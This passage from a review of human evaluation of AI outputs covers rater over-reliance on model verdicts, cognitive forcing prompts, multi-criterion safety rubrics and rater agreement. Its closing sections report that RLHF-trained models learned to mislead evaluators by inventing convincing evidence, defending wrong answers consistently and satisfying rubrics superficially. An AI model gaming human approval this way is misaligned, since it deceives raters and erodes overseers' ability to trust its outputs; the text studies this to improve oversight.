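In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested which parts of a model's output cause over-reliance. They built a checker that searched the web, picked out quotes, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Online workers then judged the accuracy of sentences from Gemini's answers. Nine groups saw different parts of the checker's output, and a tenth worked without it.

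The main comparison used the 280 sentences the checker was least certain about. Its verdicts were right on only 60.5% of these, so raters had good reason not to accept them without checking.

Showing raters only search results and quotes worked best. This raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the checker was right and left it about the same when the checker was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help). Adding the checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the checker was right, but when it was wrong, raters did significantly worse than those without help. Showing a case for each verdict avoided this harm but brought no benefit. Si and colleagues similarly found that explanations for both sides made people less likely to follow a wrong answer but also less likely to follow a right one.

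The results support the distinction between searching and judging. Raters can let a model do much of the search and still disagree with it, but they tend to adopt its verdict in place of their own when it comes with reasons. Jain and colleagues' raters could also search the web, so they had some protection against badly chosen quotes, unlike raters who see only the model's selection.

The benefit did not last into a later round with the same pool of workers. Individual accuracy without help had by then risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences, apparently through practice. The quotes no longer made a significant difference on the uncertain sentences, and the full output with verdicts and confidence scores made raters significantly less accurate. This resembles the expertise reversal effect, but a simpler explanation is that better raters have more correct judgements that a wrong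 verdict could change.

### Corrections that disappear

Evidence from October 2026 suggests that newer models and more careful designs haven't removed the problem. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 questions, including questions about facts, deception and unsafe actions by AI agents. Committees of three raters voted on each answer. Without help, they were right 62.5% of the time, close to the 65.3% scored by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. But they made different mistakes from Sonnet, and on 12.7% of the questions the committee was right and Sonnet was wrong.

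The researchers then tried two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet listed up to three possible answers with short reasons, in random order and with none marked as preferred. In the other, Google's Gemini divided the question into smaller ones, answered those where its confidence was high, and left the rest to the rater.

| | Possible answers from Sonnet | Smaller questions from Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy, without and with help | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
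| Change when the model was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |
| Accuracy when the model was wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Out of 1,000 questions, Sonnet got about 347 wrong. Committees working alone would have answered 127 of those correctly, but committees that saw Sonnet's suggestions would have answered only 71 correctly. Overall accuracy barely changed, but more than 40% of the useful corrections were lost. With both kinds of help, raters also became worse at recognising unsafe plans and better at approving safe ones.

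In a test of detecting lies, raters picked from a list of answers without knowing which was Sonnet's first choice. When that choice was wrong and another answer on the list was right, they chose the right one only 11% of the time, well below the one in three expected from guessing. Because they didn't know Sonnet's first choice, they were not simply deferring to it. The wrong answers may have been more persuasive, or raters may have been inclined to make the same mistakes anyway. Gemini's help had a different weakness in a test of cultural knowledge. It filled in 96% of the smaller questions, so raters mostly reviewed answers and had little left to work out.

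Shi and colleagues describe these as observational comparisons, so differences other than the help may have contributed to the results. The pattern still matches the earlier experiments, in which researchers varied what people saw.

A project can avoid influencing its raters by having them work separately from the model, then deciding whether to trust the raters or the model on each claim. Jain and colleagues used the model's verdict when its confidence was high and a majority vote of human raters on the 280 uncertain sentences. This raised accuracy on all 1,918 sentences from 87.7% for the model alone to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when the raters had the model's quotes.

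But the checker was confident in more than half of its mistakes, about 125 of 236, and no rater saw those. The method also depends on how well confidence predicts errors. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), combining human and AI judgements added only 0.4 percentage points to the AI's accuracy. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and types of help. Even with the best rule for each combination chosen in hindsight, the results averaged 0.3 points below people alone or the model alone, whichever was better.

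### Prompts that make raters think first

Cognitive forcing steps, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause, interrupt quick decisions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such steps with 199 people who had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals. A simulated AI suggested answers with explanations and was right 75% of the time. Some people saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to ask for it, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer first.

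When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient only 8% of the time. With a forcing step, they followed it 48% of the time and were right 27% of the time. But people without AI were right on 49% of the same meals, so the forcing step recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions. Across all meals, accuracy was nearly the same with a forcing step (57%) as without one (56%).

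*DeepFact*'s specialists had also given their own answers first, which may help explain why the checker seldom misled them. They had expertise and an incentive as well, so the order of the steps can't be the whole explanation. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, none of the three steps worked significantly better than the others.

These steps may be hard to keep in a project that pays for speed. A 30-second wait on each of the six Dalvorin claims would add three minutes to the task. People also tended to dislike the designs that protected them best. On the full task, which also involved choosing a replacement ingredient, the steps significantly improved accuracy when the suggestion was wrong only for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

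Asking raters a more specific question might work better than making them pause. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some with a planted error. One group had to name an assumption behind a step in the plan, a second had to imagine what would happen if an important step changed or failed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

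Asking participants to name an assumption reduced over-reliance the most, and it didn't increase the load they reported. Asking them to imagine a change as well seemed to add nothing and may have been harmful. But participants thought imagining a change was more helpful, so a project shouldn't choose between prompts by asking raters which they prefer.

The tasks were very different from checking claims against passages, but the assumption question suits claim 5 well. If a model marks the claim as supported, a form could include the question, "What does this verdict take for granted?" The verdict assumes that a dose tested in people with healthy kidneys also applies to people with kidney disease. A rater who writes that down has found the error. The question would help less if the rater had seen only the two shortened quotes, since neither mentions the trial patients' kidneys.

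### Testing for over-reliance

Asking raters about effort would not reveal whether they had stopped judging, because a low rating can mean either that the model saved them from searching or that they let it decide. Buçinca and colleagues' participants rated the task's difficulty on a five-point scale at 3.66 without the AI, 2.86 with immediate suggestions and 2.84 with a forcing step. The last two ratings are nearly the same, but when the AI's suggestion was wrong, participants were accurate 8% of the time with immediate suggestions and 27% with the forcing step.

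To measure over-reliance, a project needs known-answer items, including some that the model judges wrongly, and a group of raters who judge the same items without seeing the model's verdict. *DeepFact* instead counted how often raters changed their verdict after seeing the model's, which requires each rater to commit to a verdict first. Committing first may reduce over-reliance, so the result may not apply to a project that shows the model's verdict straight away.

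The test has to be fairly large. One effect it might look for is a drop from 60% to 50% in raters' accuracy on items the model gets wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance level, a project would need about 390 verdicts on such items in each group. If the model is right 95% of the time, raters in each group would have to give about 7,800 verdicts to see that many natural mistakes. Planting wrong model verdicts is quicker but, as with planted errors, too many would put raters on their guard.

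The planted verdicts also have to be as persuasive as real ones. A wrong verdict on claim 5 would test little if it gave no reasons. It should include the two exact quotes and a fluent explanation, because a rater would see both if a model made the mistake itself.

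## Safety judgements that combine several criteria

Giving raters a model's verdict or a better layout mainly helps them decide whether the passages support a claim. To judge safety, they also have to work out what would happen if the user acted on the answer.

### Faithful but dangerous, unfaithful but harmless

An answer can be faithful to the source passage but unsafe, or the reverse. A chatbot might make any of these statements to the user with moderate kidney disease.

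| Statement | Faithful? | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| "The usual dose is 40 mg once a day." Passage A gives this dose, but the manufacturer has since cut it to 20 mg. | Yes | No |
| "Adults with moderate kidney disease can take Dalvorin." The answer leaves out the kidney test every three months. | Yes | No |
| "Dalvorin first went on sale in 2019." No passage gives a date. | No | Yes |
| "Ask your kidney clinic before you start." No passage gives this advice. | No | Yes |

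A rater needs knowledge from outside the passages to reject the outdated dose, but has to ignore such knowledge when checking faithfulness. A rater who judges both safety and faithfulness on one form must keep switching between two rules about what counts as evidence.

To notice the missing kidney test, the rater has to compare the answer with an idea of what a complete answer would contain. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a test of Chinese medical models, provides this idea as a rubric, a list of what a good answer should include. One failure it describes is leaving out warning signs or the conditions for an emergency referral. A rubric item such as "mentions the kidney test" lets the rater check for an omission by answering yes or no, but only if the rubric's writer thought of the test.

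Some dangers come from a combination of claims. Suppose the 40 mg dose is still current and the answer reads, "Adults with moderate kidney disease can take Dalvorin but need a kidney function test every three months. The usual dose is 40 mg once a day." The passages support both sentences, and neither is dangerous alone. But a user with kidney disease will probably conclude that 40 mg is the right dose for them, which no passage supports. The answer gets full marks whether a formula averages the verdicts, takes the lowest one or weights each claim by its potential harm. A rater can see the problem only by reading the sentences together, with the user's condition in mind.

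### Rating several qualities at once

Suppose a form asks whether the answer is faithful, whether it could cause harm, whether it leaves out a warning and whether it is clear. According to cognitive load theory, extra questions mainly add time if the rater can answer them one after another. The question about clarity is of this kind because the rater can answer it without remembering medical details, such as those about kidneys.

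Unlike the other criteria, harm depends on the rater's other answers. A dose that the source passage doesn't support is less dangerous if the next sentence tells the user to confirm it with a clinic, and more dangerous if the user has kidney disease. The rater has to keep the dose, the lack of support, the user's condition and any warning in mind together. A form that asks about every criterion at once also gives the rater several definitions to remember.

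### Experiments with medical examiners

The closest experiments come from medical education, where examiners watch trainees treat a patient and score several skills. Examiners often disagree, and schools have usually responded with more training or a new form. Walter Tavares and Kevin Eva suggested in a 2013 review, reprinted in *The Impact of Mental Workload on Rater Performance and Behaviour* (Tavares, 2014), that the task itself might demand too much. A common form for observing trainee doctors covers six qualities, and an examiner who focuses on one may miss evidence about another.

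Tavares tested this with 44 senior paramedic students, who watched three nine-minute videos of people treating a patient with a heart problem. Some students rated seven qualities, and others rated only two of them, history gathering and procedural skill. All of the students named relevant behaviours aloud while they watched. In *Selecting and Simplifying*, Tavares, Ginsburg and Eva (2016) repeated the experiment with 85 experienced examiners. Both experiments compared the groups on the two qualities that everyone rated.

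| | Rated seven qualities | Rated two qualities |
|---|---|---|
| Students: reliability | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Examiners: reliability of ten raters' average | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Examiners: procedural behaviours named | 23.5% | 36.2% |
| Examiners: history-gathering behaviours named | 24.0% | 38.6% |

Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores, from 0 to 1, that comes from real differences between the trainees. The two reliability rows cannot be compared with each other because the examiners' figures average ten people. A single examiner's scores had a reliability of only about 0.1 in either group, so a shorter form did not make one examiner's opinion dependable.

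Interviews with the examiners who rated seven qualities help explain the difference. Some concentrated on the qualities they considered most important, while others looked for obvious errors, so two examiners could watch the same video and judge different parts of it. Half of the examiners also had to rate the actors in the video, but this had no clear effect, apparently because they ignored the actors.

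These results fit cognitive load theory, but the measurements of load are mixed. The students' scores on NASA-TLX were nearly identical in the two groups, and the difference in how quickly they switched off a buzzer on their arm could have been due to chance. The examiners who rated seven qualities did report more effort, 6.1 compared with 5.4 on a nine-point scale. Another, simpler explanation for the missing behaviours is that people who rated seven qualities had more to say while the video kept running, so they may have noticed some behaviours without having time to name them.

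### Dividing the qualities among raters

In *Asking for Less and Getting More*, Tavares, Sadowski and Eva (2018) gave some raters less to judge. Twenty-three paramedic educators rated six qualities each, while 64 others rated two each. The researchers then combined the scores and comments from groups of three from the 64 to cover all six qualities.

| | One rater, six qualities | Three raters, two qualities each |
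|---|---|---|
| Agreement between complete sets of scores (reliability) | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Comments per video | 27.7 | 42.9 |
| Sets of comments that skipped a quality on at least one video | 70% | 24% |
| Comments that the video clearly confirmed | 23.1% | 24.9% |
| Comments that were clearly false | 3.2% | 3.2% |

Three raters also use three times as much paid time. Each made about 14 comments per video, roughly half as many as a rater who judged all six qualities. Some of the gain in reliability may also come from averaging. By the standard formula, the average of three independent raters with a reliability of 0.58 has a reliability of 0.81. If the figures in the table describe the total score over all six qualities, averaging could account for nearly all of the improvement.

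The last two rows come closest to measuring accuracy, and they show no significant difference. Raters who had fewer qualities to assess collectively noticed more, but their comments were no more likely to be right. Nearly two-thirds of the comments in both groups were subjective judgements that the researchers did not classify as true or false.

Longer forms do not always make raters less accurate. Paravattil and Wilby (2019), in *Optimizing assessors' mental workload in rater-based assessment*, describe an experiment in which examiners were about equally accurate with 20 and 40 checklist items, averaging 86%. This fits the theory if each item is a separate yes-or-no question. However, Tavares cites two studies from the early 1990s in which actors playing patients completed checklists less accurately as the lists grew. The actors had to perform in the consultation as well as observe it, which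 may have left them less capacity for the checklist.

### From a video to a page of text

The examiners could not pause or rewind the videos, so they had no second chance to see anything they missed. A rater can read the Dalvorin answer once for faithfulness and again for missing warnings. At an ordinary reading speed, each reading of its roughly 50 words takes less than 15 seconds. If raters have enough time, adding qualities to judge should therefore harm ratings of text less than it harmed ratings of video.

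The examiners' shortcuts are more likely to carry over to raters. A rater with a tight deadline may read the answer once, concentrate on the quality that seems most important and judge the others from a general impression. Dangers that arise from two statements together are also still hard to spot in written answers, because rereading each sentence separately does not show what a user would conclude from both.

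A developer could test this by giving one group of raters a single question at a time and another group the whole form. Half of each group would have plenty of time per answer and half very little, with the same total time limits for both groups. The theory predicts that separate questions would help most when time is short. The test should include answers whose claims are safe individually but dangerous together, because separate questions might make those harder to catch.

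### One rule at a time

DeepMind's work on its chatbot Sparrow is an early example of asking raters separate safety questions. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) gave Sparrow 23 short rules, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice. Raters judged whether a conversation broke one particular rule, and the researchers worded each rule so that people could understand it without reading the others.

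To compare this with a single broad question, the researchers had two raters independently judge 1,078 conversations against each rule. No rater judged more than five rules per conversation, to avoid fatigue. Agreement (alpha) was 0.53 on whether a conversation had broken any of the specific harm rules and 0.37 on whether it had broken a general rule against harmful statements. This shows that specific rules made raters more consistent, but it doesn't show that the rules made raters more accurate, because the researchers had no established verdicts to compare the judgements with.

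Another part of the study suggests that people overlook criteria they have only seen in a list. Participants tried to make the chatbot break either one specific rule or the general one. Those with the general rule saw all the specific harm rules in their instructions, yet they seemed less likely to think of some of them, such as the one about financial advice. But at least 19 of the 566 conversations in which people tried to break the general rule contained harms that no specific rule covered, so a form made up only of specific rules would have no place to record them.

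### What newer rubrics show about agreement

Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 often score several criteria separately. Agreement varies a great deal between criteria, and scoring a vague one separately does not make raters agree on it. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three people judged a chatbot that answers students' questions about policies. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.89 on whether the sources supported an answer and 0.69 on whether the answer was correct. In *MATRI* (2026), three medical professionals judged answers about maternal health. Their agreement (a weighted kappa) was 0.45 for correctness, 0.37 for how well the answer suited local conditions and 0.14 for communication.

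Raters may also roughly agree on how bad an answer is without choosing the same score. In *FIGS* (2026), trained raters used a four-point scale to score the severity of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or go along with them. Their scores matched only 53–55% of the time, but about 92% were within one point of each other. A one-point difference matters most when it decides whether an answer is safe enough to publish.

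Raters can agree less on separate criteria than on an overall score. The raters in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), who marked students' written answers, disagreed on most of the economics criteria but agreed more on the overall result. A total can hide disagreement. For example, if one rater marks an answer as faithful but missing a warning, and another marks it as unfaithful but complete, both give it one point out of two.

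Rewriting the criteria may help more than separating them. In *HarmPot* (2024), a study of harmful social media posts, agreement on how much harm a post could cause rose from 0.25 to 0.53 after the researchers merged overlapping categories, added some new ones and clarified the guidelines. They made these changes together, so the study cannot show which helped.

Serious safety problems are rare, which also makes agreement between raters harder to measure. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that measures corrected for chance can become unstable when nearly every verdict is the same. Suppose two raters each flag two answers out of 100. Their kappa is 1 if they flag the same two, 0.49 if they have one in common, and about −0.02 if they have none in common. The plain percentage of agreement is at least 96% in all three cases.

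### More consistent or more accurate

None of these comparisons shows that separate scores are more accurate than one overall verdict. A measure that looks like accuracy may only describe agreement. For example, *LiveMedBench* (2026), another medical test, treats one doctor's verdicts as correct and scores a second doctor against them.

*RubricBench* (2026) measures accuracy, but it compares good rubrics with poor ones and has no group that gives an overall verdict without a rubric. When the AI model Gemini chose between pairs of answers, it was right 83% of the time with rubrics written by people and 54% with rubrics written by a model. People's accuracy fell in a similar way. In one case, a model's rubric put the user's instructions ahead of safety, and an answer that broke the safety policy was accepted as a result. A careful rater can therefore reach the wrong verdict when the criteria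 are badly chosen.

### Answers shaped by what raters miss

Developers often use raters' verdicts to train models as well as to evaluate them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a program learns to predict which answers people will approve of, and developers then train the model to produce answers with higher predicted approval. The resulting answers may be better or may only look better to raters.

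In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the reading test, 35 people had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, along with the model's argument for it. In the programming test, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

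| Test and source of the training signal | Wrong outputs that people accepted | People's verdicts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests of the program | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The middle column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. People's overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the models became barely more accurate. The evaluators did not put in less effort. They used the full three minutes in both versions of the reading test, and the programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

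Training added what cognitive load theory calls extraneous load. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and picked out fragments of the passage that seemed to support them. They also defended wrong answers more consistently, which removed a useful clue, because workers in Si and colleagues' experiment most often recognised a wrong explanation by its contradictions. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read too, so evaluators relied more on their own simple tests, which the programs often passed.

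Evaluators had three minutes, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,800 words, which would take 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. They had to rely heavily on the model's argument. They might have caught more errors with more time, but time pressure does not explain the whole result. The ratings used for the first row of the table came from people with no time limit, and training on those ratings still produced more convincing wrong answers. When Wen and colleagues trained models on whether the answers were actually correct, the models misled people far less often and became more accurate.

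The experiment used small models that are now obsolete, so its percentages are a poor guide to current models. Evaluators also gave only one verdict per answer, and Wen and colleagues leave open whether more detailed feedback would be harder to exploit. A rubric might help by making raters look for specific faults, but training could also reward whatever satisfies the rubric. If raters have to check whether an answer mentions a kidney test, a model could learn to mention the test without explaining who needs it or how often.

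### Why classroom material is different

Researchers choose the material for cognitive load experiments in advance. Like a textbook, it can confuse pupils, but it does not adapt to them, so an error that one pupil misses does not become more common in the next pupil's lesson. The nearest equivalent to an error that adapts is a tempting wrong option in a multiple-choice question. Wen and colleagues' reading test used the wrong option that had received the most votes, but that option stays the same however many people choose it.

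Training on raters' verdicts can make the remaining errors harder to catch even if the model never becomes more persuasive. Suppose a model makes 60 plain fabrications and 40 false combinations like claim 5. Raters catch 90% of the fabrications and 30% of the combinations, which is 66% of all errors. If training removes every error they catch, six fabrications and 28 combinations remain. Raters who catch each kind at the same rate as before will now catch only 41% of the errors.

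The answers in this example have improved, since only 34 of 100 errors remain, but in Wen and colleagues' experiment the models became more convincing without becoming much more accurate. In both cases, known-answer items based on an older model's errors would overestimate how many of the new model's errors raters catch. A project would have to keep adding errors from the current model, including some that earlier raters missed.

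The benefit of a better screen may fade for the same reason. If exact quotes beside each claim make raters more likely to approve an answer, training on their verdicts will favour answers with exact quotes, including quotes like the two that make claim 5 look supported. Even without training on the verdicts, a developer can cause the same problem more slowly by releasing whichever version of a model scores best with raters.
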